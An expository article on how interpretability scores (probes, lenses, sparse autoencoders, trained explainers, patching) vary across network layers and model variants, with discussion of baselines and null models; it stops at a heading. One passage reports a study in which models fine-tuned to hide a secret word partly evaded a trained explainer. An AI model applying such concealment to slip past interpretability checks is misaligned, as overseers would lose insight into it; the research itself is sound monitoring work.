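# Comparing how well interpretability methods work across network layers and model variants

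## What is being compared: methods, layers and model variants

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Its methods examine the numbers a network computes between input and output, and how well they work varies by layer and by version of the model. A method that recovers a sentence's topic from the middle layers of a language model may recover nothing from layers near the input. A description that fits an internal unit may stop fitting after the model is trained further to act as a chat assistant. Researchers therefore score their methods at several depths and on several versions of a model, and compare the results. The scores are fairly easy to produce, but differences between them are harder to interpret because a score depends on the measuring method and the test data as well as on the network.

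### Layers and the residual stream

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of processing blocks, the layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

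r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention output, m(i) is the MLP output and r(0) is the token's initial vector. Substituting repeatedly, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, gives the initial vector plus everything that the layers have added so far. (The sum leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly folds into the neighbouring weights.) This matters for comparisons across depth. The stream at layer 20 contains the stream at layer 10 as one of its terms, so whatever entered early remains unless a later layer adds something that cancels or swamps it.

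Depth is a layer's position counted from the input, and relative depth is that position divided by the number of layers. Layer 9 is past the midpoint of a 16-layer model but less than a third of the way into a 32-layer one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates claims about absolute position ("always layer 3") from claims about relative position ("middle layers"), since a finding may hold at the same relative position in another model but not at the same absolute position, or vice versa.

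The content of the stream is fairly well understood at the first and last layers. At the first layer it encodes little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. At the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token. For the layers in between, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages, based on deleting and swapping layers in three families of fairly small models. Early layers join word pieces into words and names. The following layers build features of meaning from the context, layers in the second half turn these into candidate next tokens, and the last ones sharpen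 the choice. The paper adds that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once.

Later work fits this rough order. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) places the joining of word pieces in the first 6–30% of layers across twelve models. Gurnee and colleagues describe a band from about 38% to 92% of depth in which abstract concepts persist, before the final layers turn to the next output word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues report that the best guess extracted from an early layer is usually a very common word, which later layers replace with one that suits the context. The exact depths vary, however. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), answers to questions about family relations become readable from around two-thirds of depth, at a point that is consistent within a model family but differs between families. *Demystifying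 the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) measured the contribution of layers by removing them and concluded that the use of depth varies with the task, the metric and the model. The idea that middle layers hold meaning is therefore only a reasonable first expectation.

### The methods

The smallest unit that researchers usually try to interpret is the neuron, a hidden unit inside a layer's MLP whose activation at each token is a single number. A person or another language model reads the texts on which the neuron is most active and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". An explanation score measures how well the description predicts when the neuron is active. But many neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated. One way to address this problem is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum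 of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction in the set is a feature, which can be described in the same way as a neuron. (Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept.) Neurons are still useful, though. On grammar tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues could account for the model's behaviour with about as few neurons as SAE features, provided they used the neurons' activations inside the MLP instead of the MLP's output.

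Other methods are used to find what information a whole activation vector carries. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations, such as part of speech, sentiment or whether a statement is true. A lens translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a map fitted for that layer, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens instead uses a map of the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the model's present and later outputs.

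A trained explainer answers questions about activations in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds each explainer by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study on about a million examples. The explainer's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The method rescales the studied model's activations and adds them to the explainer's residual stream at the placeholders.

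Steering and activation patching intervene in the model's computation. Steering adds a vector, scaled by a chosen strength, to a layer's activations to change what the model does. The vector is often the mean activation on examples of a behaviour minus the mean on examples without it. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input over the corresponding activation in a run on another. If the second run's output moves towards the first run's, the replaced activation influenced the output.

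Most of these methods need fitting before use. Each probe, tuned lens, SAE, steering vector or trained explainer has its own training set and settings, and often a random seed. A researcher who compares ten layers with probes has fitted ten probes, which may not be equally good.

### The variants

A base model is the reference network in a comparison, and a variant is a changed version of it. Trott identifies a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, which is a convenient way to see how much a variant differs from its base model.

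Fine-tuned variants differ least from the base model. They keep its architecture and continue training from its weights on new data. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, is a familiar example. Barez and colleagues point out that undesirable behaviours such as sycophancy often arise during fine-tuning, which is why the comparison matters in practice. Developers make an edited variant by altering selected weights to change a particular fact, and an unlearned variant by trying to remove a body of knowledge.

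Compressed variants need fewer computing resources to run because their makers have stored the weights at lower precision (quantisation), deleted parts of the network (pruning) or trained a smaller network to imitate the larger one (distillation). They can behave much like the original even with many parts removed. Lad and colleagues cite work in which removing about 70% of attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, had minimal impact on task performance. Researchers also train new models with a different architecture or training objective, sometimes to make them easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of the weights to zero.

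What can fairly be compared depends on whether one model was fine-tuned from the other. Layer 20 of a fine-tuned model is a modified version of layer 20 of its base model, and their vectors have the same number of dimensions, so a tool fitted to one will at least run on the other. Karvonen and colleagues rely on this when they train an explainer only on the base model, at 25%, 50% and 75% of depth, and then apply it to fine-tuned variants. A newly trained model's layers don't derive from another model's in this way. Trott observes that the same attention head may do different jobs in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data.

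Features can be hard to match even between models that share an origin. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and Barez and colleagues warn that current SAE-based comparisons cannot distinguish a rotated feature from one that fine-tuning introduced.

### Present, used and found

People discussing interpretability scores tend to conflate whether the model contains some information at a given layer, whether it uses that information there to produce its output, and whether a particular tool found it.

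A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a toy network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The network receives three numbers i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and a third holds k. The output copies the second unit and ignores the others. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, yet setting that unit to any other value would leave the output unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early probing work had largely assumed that networks use the information probes find. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between availability and causal use as well established.

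Real networks show the same gap in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count objects, then applied probes and activation patching to each layer. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching the activations at those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, but patching the activations there flipped the answer. Ranking the layers by probe accuracy would therefore have put the influential ones near the bottom. The experiment used one small model and a synthetic task. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that removing SAE features that both a probe and the model rely on changes the output substantially more than removing the same number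 of features that only the probe relies on.

A tool can also miss information that is present. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. A trained explainer built for the original model named the word in 94% of cases. An explainer built for the fine-tuned copy itself did worse, naming it in 35%. Linear probes could still recover the word from inside the second explainer, so the information had reached it but did not come out in the answer. Anyone who used only that explainer might well have concluded that the fine-tuned model barely represented the word.

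Tools can also overestimate what a model has computed. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an explainer may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and infer its answer from that text. It then scores well even if the model under study never computed the answer.

A low score is similarly ambiguous. A probe can score low because the property is absent or because the probe is too weak to extract it. Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens returned almost nothing intelligible in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they acknowledge that the lens might be failing there. So they checked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. They fed the model blends of two country names and tracked where the activation lay between its positions for the two unblended names. In early layers, it followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of depth, where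 the lens also began to work, it settled near one country or the other. This is decent evidence that something in the model changes at that depth, though a better lens might still find something in the earlier layers.

An invented example shows how one number can mix the answers to all three questions. Suppose a 32-layer model has to continue "The athletes that the managers like" with "do" and not "does", a sentence of the type Arora and colleagues use. Information that the subject is plural must get from "athletes" to the end of the sentence. A researcher fits a probe at the word "athletes" and finds the direction it uses to separate plural from singular. The researcher then replaces the activation's component along that direction with the one from the singular version of the sentence. The score is the share of sentences in which the verb changes. Suppose it is 80% at layer 10 and 30% at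 layer 20.

The layers in between may have cancelled the plural signal at this position, leaving little to swap. Another possibility is that the signal is intact but the attention heads that carry it to the end of the sentence are in layers 12 to 18, so a change at layer 20 comes too late for most sentences. A third possibility is that the signal is intact and later layers still depend on it, but by layer 20 it lies along several directions and the probe has captured only one of them.

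Swapping the entire vector at "athletes" removes the need for the probe. If the verb changes in 80% of sentences at layer 20 as well, the probe was the problem. If it still changes in only 30%, either the later layers depend little on this position, or another position carries the same information and compensates for the loss. A more flexible probe can then test whether the plural signal is still there, though if it fails to find the signal, the signal is probably, but not certainly, absent.

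### Attributing a difference

A configuration is a combination of method, layer, model and settings that receives a score. When two configurations score differently, deciding whether the layer or the model variant caused the difference means ruling out other causes. One possible cause is the tool. An SAE trained on less text at layer 20 than at layer 10 will probably score worse at layer 20, whatever the model contains. Another is the data. If a base model and its chat version each write their own replies, the activations come from different texts, which may explain the difference in scores.

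Models that differ only in their random seed can also develop differently. Trott examined nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of research models all trained on the same data, and looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in every seed, but the layer they appeared in varied considerably more.

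## Choosing a score and a baseline that mean the same at every depth

The same score often means different things at different layers, which makes comparisons across layers unreliable. A probe with 70% accuracy has done well compared with guessing at 50%, but badly if a probe at the same layer of a network with random weights reaches 72%. An explanation score of 0.8 may come from features that respond to a single word at one layer and from features that respond to a topic at another. Each score therefore needs a lower reference point from the same layer and, where possible, an upper one.

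### Scores for written descriptions

For most explanation scores, a language model judge uses the description of a neuron or feature to predict its activity on new passages. The scores differ in what the judge has to predict.

In simulation, the older standard, the judge predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The research group EleutherAI warns that simulation favours descriptions that are too broad. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A judge given the description "fires on the word stop" would mark every "stop" but could still score highly, because researchers usually run simulation only on passages where the feature is active.

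Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat the description as a classifier instead. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. A description that names the right token but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection, so both tests are worth running.

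Researchers often summarise the judge's answers as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen active example above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of the share of active examples in the test. The chance level for plain accuracy depends on that share, so it differs between layers tested on different mixes of examples.

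Fuzzing is a reasonable default. It takes about 20,000 input tokens for 100 passages, compared with 105,000 for the more efficient form of simulation. Paulo and colleagues also found that, across 81 descriptions, fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Even so, the scores are not comparable across depth. Some features fire on one token whatever surrounds it, so a single word describes them completely. EleutherAI looked for them in GPT-2 by placing a feature's trigger token among 19 random ones and checking whether the feature still fired. Such features made up a substantial part of the early layers, which makes it easier for the describing model to score well there.

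Near the output, some features have no clear pattern in the text that activates them but have a clear effect on what the model generates next. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has a detection score of only 0.6. For such cases they propose intervention scoring, in which the judge has to link the description to text generated while the feature is artificially active. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on intervention scoring than the rest. A fall in explanation scores towards the output may therefore mean that the descriptions cover what activates the features when they should cover the features' effect on the generated text.

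Scores also depend on which passages are used for testing. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found accuracy up to 20% higher on passages from the top tenth of a feature's activations than on those from the bottom tenth. The paper's own test uses no description. A judge sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing gives 20% accuracy, and people averaged 65% on 56 features. The test is useful when a researcher suspects that the model writing the descriptions, rather than the features, gets worse at some layers.

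### Scores for probes and SAEs

Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. Its chance level is the share of the most common class, which stays fixed across layers if the examples do. The ceiling is a bigger problem. If every layer scores about 97% on part of speech, only the remaining three points or so can distinguish the layers, and some of those are errors in the labels. Depth also changes which shortcuts a probe can use. Close to the input, it can easily identify the word, which is nearly enough to predict the part of speech because most words have one usual part of speech.

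For an SAE, the most basic question is how closely its output x̂ matches the activation x. The squared error alone is a poor guide because activations tend to grow along the residual stream. They can do so even without learning. In a randomised network that Heap and colleagues studied (more on this experiment below), the strongest activations of three sampled features were about 3 at layer 0, 22 at layer 4 and 80 at layer 20. Explained variance corrects for scale by dividing the error by the spread of the activations around their mean:

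explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A high explained variance does not show that the SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all from the most frequent ones.

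Loss recovered measures whether the model still works when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. Its scale runs from the loss with zeros in place of the activation (L_zero) to the loss of the intact model (L_intact):

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_intact)

The percentage of loss recovered is hard to compare across layers because L_zero, the loss when a component's output is zeroed, varies with depth. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 1 raises the loss to 5.00, and replacing that output with an SAE's reconstruction gives 3.10, so the SAE recovers 95%. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 15 raises the loss only to 3.10, and an SAE there gives 3.02, so it recovers 80%. The layer 15 SAE gets the lower score even though it increases the loss by only a fifth as much (0.02 versus 0.10). Reporting the increase in loss next to the percentage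 avoids this confusion.

### Recovery and small denominators

Loss recovered is one case of a more general score. For steering, patching and other interventions, recovery is

R = (E_method − E_0) / (E_reference − E_0)

where E_0 is the outcome without intervention, E_method the outcome with the method under test, and E_reference the outcome with a reference intervention, such as swapping the entire activation vector. R is 0 if the method changes nothing and 1 if it does as much as the reference. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

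The recovery ratio makes layers comparable only if the reference raises accuracy by much more than the noise at each layer. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.52 without intervention, 0.56 with the reference and 0.54 with the method. Recovery is 0.02/0.04, or 50%. If noise shifts the method's accuracy by one percentage point, to 0.53 or 0.55, recovery becomes 25% or 75%. If noise instead lowers the reference's accuracy to 0.55, recovery becomes 67%. At a layer where the reference reaches 0.92 and the method 0.72, recovery is again 50%, but a one-point shift in the method's accuracy changes it only to 47.5% or 52.5%.

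Small denominators tend to occur at particular depths. For instance, the reference gap closes once attention has carried the information to another token position. A plot of recovery by layer can then fluctuate most where the least is happening. It helps to print the three raw values beside R, with a confidence interval, and to omit R where the gap is not much larger than the noise. When a test has many sentences, it is also safer to average the numerators and denominators separately and then divide, because otherwise a few sentences with tiny denominators can dominate the average.

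### What the scores give on networks that have learned nothing

A zero point such as random guessing shows that a method found something, but not that training put it there. To check this, a researcher can run the same method on a null model, a network that lacks the structure of interest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did so for SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

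- the trained model;
- a version with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a word never looks the same twice.

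They trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied, which was every layer in the small models and every fourth layer in the largest. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and acted as judge, and the main score was the AUROC for fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped from layer to layer, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks, and often far lower for the control. The result held with ten times as much SAE training data on a subset of the models, and with other SAE sizes on one of them. A network that has learned nothing can therefore get respectable explanation scores at every depth.

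The trained and randomised models still had different features, however. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated each feature most, added up its activation for each distinct token, and computed the entropy of these totals. Entropy is low if one token accounts for nearly all the activation and high if many tokens share it. In the trained models it rose with depth. In the randomised ones it stayed low throughout, so even in the last layers their features responded to only one or a few tokens. One randomised feature at layer 24 had "tasks" as the active token in all its top examples. The noise control had high entropy at every layer, but its descriptions failed. Only the trained network had features that were spread over many tokens and still matched their descriptions. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, but it showed a difference between layers that the explanation score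 did not.

Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanation scores did clearly separate trained from random one-layer transformers. They also found that randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and that the gap between randomised and trained models narrowed as the models grew. SAE size may be part of the reason. Their SAEs had 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, which is about 33,000 in the smallest model and 262,000 in the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has some 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs have room for a separate feature for every token.

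In a study of chess models, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A chess concept such as a knight fork is a relation between several pieces, so no single input symbol reveals it. In text, many words are rare and have a meaning of their own, so a feature that detects one word already looks like a concept. The gap between trained and random networks therefore seems to be visible when the SAE is small or when the tested concepts do not match single tokens. For large language models and ordinary text, it is safer to assume that the explanation score alone will not show the gap. However, the direct evidence comes from one model family, and only the smallest model was tested with more than one seed.

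With probes, too, the choice of baseline changes which layers seem to hold the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes trained on each layer of a network with probes trained on the same layer of 100 randomised copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of BERT, an older language model, beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies.

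A third task was to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. After they passed through randomised layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, while in the trained model it stayed above the randomised values. The null score therefore varies with depth, so subtracting the same constant from every layer would misstate the difference between the trained and randomised models.

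A baseline can also randomize part of the tool. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real models but kept some of the SAEs' parameters at or near their random starting values. In one variant, the feature directions were random and fixed. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. A third fixed the weights that determine when each feature fires. The table gives results for one SAE type at two layers of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, with the best of these variants for each score.

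| Score | Layer 12, fully trained | Layer 12, best frozen | Layer 19, fully trained | Layer 19, best frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Probe accuracy from a single feature | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.806 | 0.758 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.512 | 0.509 |

About three quarters of the rise in the probing score at layer 19 also appears with the frozen SAEs, and the rest is smaller than the spread between random seeds. The entire fall in the editing score appears with them too. Without the frozen columns, layer 19 would look clearly better for probing and clearly worse for editing. The editing score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit with no effect would score around 0.5, so there is probably little successful editing to compare at layer 19.

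The paper concludes that these scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. That is fair, but the frozen variant that nearly matched full training on descriptions (0.88 against 0.90) was only partly random. Its directions could move, and a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows 36% of a vector's squared length to lie in a new direction. The variant also learned without restriction when each feature should fire. When the firing weights were random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

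### Two older controls

Both kinds of null model have precursors. In image recognition, a saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps by randomising a trained network one layer at a time, from the output down to the input, and recomputing the map after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change, and plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM maps showed no change however much of the network was random, so they could not have explained its decisions. Visual inspection was not enough to notice this, because the outline of a bird could remain visible after several blocks of layers were randomised.

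*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified an existing method to pass the check by making it more sensitive to the weights, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applied the check to a new image model. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result depends on how one randomises the weights. In one of its experiments, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, and stayed there. Every signal passes through the last layer, so randomising it can spoil the map even if the earlier layers are intact. The check is therefore a poor way to rank layers, although it does show whether a method depends on learned weights.

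The classic control for probes changes the task and keeps the network the same. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 tags they used for parts of speech, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

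On the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The extra 0.1 points in tagging accuracy probably came from the stronger probe rather than a better representation.

The control also reversed a comparison between layers. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer beat the second on accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, as several earlier studies had found, but the second layer led on selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe there relies on it. The ranking did not reverse when they probed for grammatical links between words with a bilinear probe, which is about as simple as a linear one. There the first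 layer kept a slight lead in selectivity, 6.7 to 6.2. Still, the first result shows that a lead of 0.6 points in accuracy can reflect how easy it is to memorise words more than it reflects grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) objects that the control task, with its random labels, is unlike language. In language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, and the best possible probe only memorises labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that takes a lot of effort to fit then gets a worse score, without special tuning.

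*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity is misleading. Its probe was a pretrained language model, which learned the random labels with 74.48% accuracy. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, but ranked best in a test against randomised networks. Control accuracy is less informative about the activations when the probe can learn more on its own.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the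 real labels among activations at the same position, leaving position as the only information about the label. The paper fitted both controls separately for each task and layer. Selectivity, here the probe's AUROC on the real labels minus its AUROC on the shuffled ones, was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers. It averaged about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Matching the null model to the method

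A good null model removes only what the claim is about and keeps everything else that could produce the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build one and notes that each suits a different question. The pairings below draw on that list and on the experiments above.

| Method | Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trained embeddings with randomised layers | Did the layers add anything to the token vectors? |
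| Probe with a hidden layer | Control task with random labels | Could the probe have memorised the answer? |
| Descriptions of SAE features | SAE on a randomised network, plus token entropy | Do the features go beyond single tokens? |
| SAE | SAE with frozen random parts | Did fitting the directions matter? |
| Descriptions of neurons | Random rotation of the activations | Are single neurons special, or would any direction do? |
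| Saliency map | Layer-by-layer randomisation | Does the map depend on learned weights? |
| Steering or patching | Random vector of the same length at the same layer | Does the direction matter, or only the size of the push? |

A mismatched null model can make the test uninformative. For example, a random rotation is a useless baseline for a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction. Loss recovered is meaningless on a randomised network, because the network predicts badly with or without the SAE. The frozen SAE is the better baseline for that metric because it leaves the model intact.

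The scale of the random weights also matters. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the network at initialisation did, probably because redrawing preserved the size of the weights. Anyone who compares a base model with a variant should therefore randomise each model from its own weights and compute the null score at every layer compared.

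Comparing against null models need not take much compute. A permutation-style test ranks the real score among the scores from B null models, and the smallest p-value it can give is 1/(B + 1). Twenty null models can therefore give a p-value just below 0.05 for one layer chosen in advance, but they are not enough for the best of thirty layers.

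## Describing neurons and features layer by layer

To compare written descriptions across depth, a researcher repeats the same procedure at every layer. The researcher takes a random sample of the layer's units, which may be neurons or SAE features, then runs the model on a large body of text and records where each unit is active. For each unit, a language model, the describer, reads some of the passages where the unit is active and writes a description. A judge then scores the description on passages the describer has not seen. The layer's score is the average over the sample.

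Paulo and colleagues followed this procedure for SAE features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens, in passages of 256 tokens. For each feature, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens highlighted. They estimated the cost at about $200 per million features.

Passage length can also affect some layers more than others. In SAEs with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never fired in the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, only 5% never fired. Roughly a tenth of the features seem to need a longer stretch of text, and Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to miss what such features respond to. These features may plausibly be more common in later layers, where context matters more. If so, short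 excerpts will lower the scores of those layers most. The average also excludes units that fire too rarely to describe, so it helps to report the share of missing units beside each layer's score.

### Top-activating and random passages

Describers usually read the passages that activate a unit most. Paulo and colleagues found that this often produces concise, specific descriptions that fail to cover the unit's weaker activations. When they drew active passages at random, the descriptions covered more of the unit's activity but sometimes fitted the strongest examples less well. Drawing passages from each tenth of the activation range could make a description too broad to be informative.

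The choice also affects scoring, where it can change the shape of the layer curve. Suppose a describer gives the label "names of rivers" to two neurons, one at layer 4 and one at layer 40. The table gives invented figures for the share of each neuron's active passages in which it is actually responding to a river's name.

| Test passages | Layer 4 neuron | Layer 40 neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest tenth of activations | 95% | 95% |
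| Random active passages | 90% | 50% |

The curve is flat with the strongest passages but falls by 40 points with random active passages. Both results are correct. The layer 40 neuron has one clear use, but it also responds more weakly to floods and ferries. Whether this should count against the description depends on whether the weak activations affect what the model does, which we can't tell from either row.

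Random passages from the whole corpus are a third option, but they mostly test whether the neuron is inactive. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, a hundred random passages of 32 tokens contain 0.32 active tokens on average, so there is usually no activation to predict. Researchers often compromise with a "top-and-random" test, which mixes the passages that activate the neuron most strongly with random ones.

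Random passages are also easy to reject. EleutherAI calls them a weak test of precision, and a weaker one as features become more specific. For example, if a feature fires only on tributaries of the Danube, the description "rivers" is too broad, but it would still separate the feature's passages from random text almost perfectly because random text seldom mentions rivers. Only passages about other rivers would expose the mistake. If one layer has more specific features than another, random counterexamples will probably inflate its score more.

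### GPT-2 XL in 2023

The belief that late layers are harder to describe comes largely from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the 20 passages out of 50,000 that activated it most and wrote a short description. GPT-4 also judged the descriptions, using simulation to score them.

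Most descriptions scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on this work, reports that scores fell with neuron depth and dropped steeply for larger models. Scores were higher on top-and-random passages than on random ones. OpenAI suggested in its announcement of the study that the method works poorly for larger models "possibly because later layers are harder to explain".

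Atkinson and Feucht describe a separate study of BERT that scored descriptions of dictionary features, a forerunner of SAE features. A language model wrote new text to match each description, and the score was how much the feature's activation rose on that text, in standard deviations. These scores also got worse in later layers, so the decline can't be due only to the use of neurons or only to the simulation test.

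Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. They started with a random direction in layer 10 and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations from the description. They then adjusted the direction so that its actual activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

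This comparison shows that layer 10 contains directions that are easy to describe. But the procedure selected the directions, and not the neurons, for a high score. A direction can also be easy to describe without having much influence on the model. Layer 10 is only about a fifth of the way through GPT-2 XL, so the result doesn't show whether late layers contain such directions too.

Even the high scores were unreliable. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) drew 300 of these at random and tested each description in two ways. First, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. Second, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5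 judge whether that text fit the description.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that made the neurons fire. One neuron, described as firing on days of the week, did not fire on a "Thursday" but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, the original score had a correlation of only −0.1 with the new one, but a weak correlation is expected when every neuron's original score is between 0.8 and 1.

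Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the test passages. Each original score came from five top-activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a description reads "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on "2000". The error can affect the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

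They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. For a neuron described as responding to years, a suitable prompt is "The year after Y is". They copied the neuron's activation from a run with one year into a run with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. This had little or no effect. However, the test is demanding for a single neuron, because if twenty neurons jointly represent the year, replacing one may change nothing even when its description is right.

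### SAE features in Gemma 2

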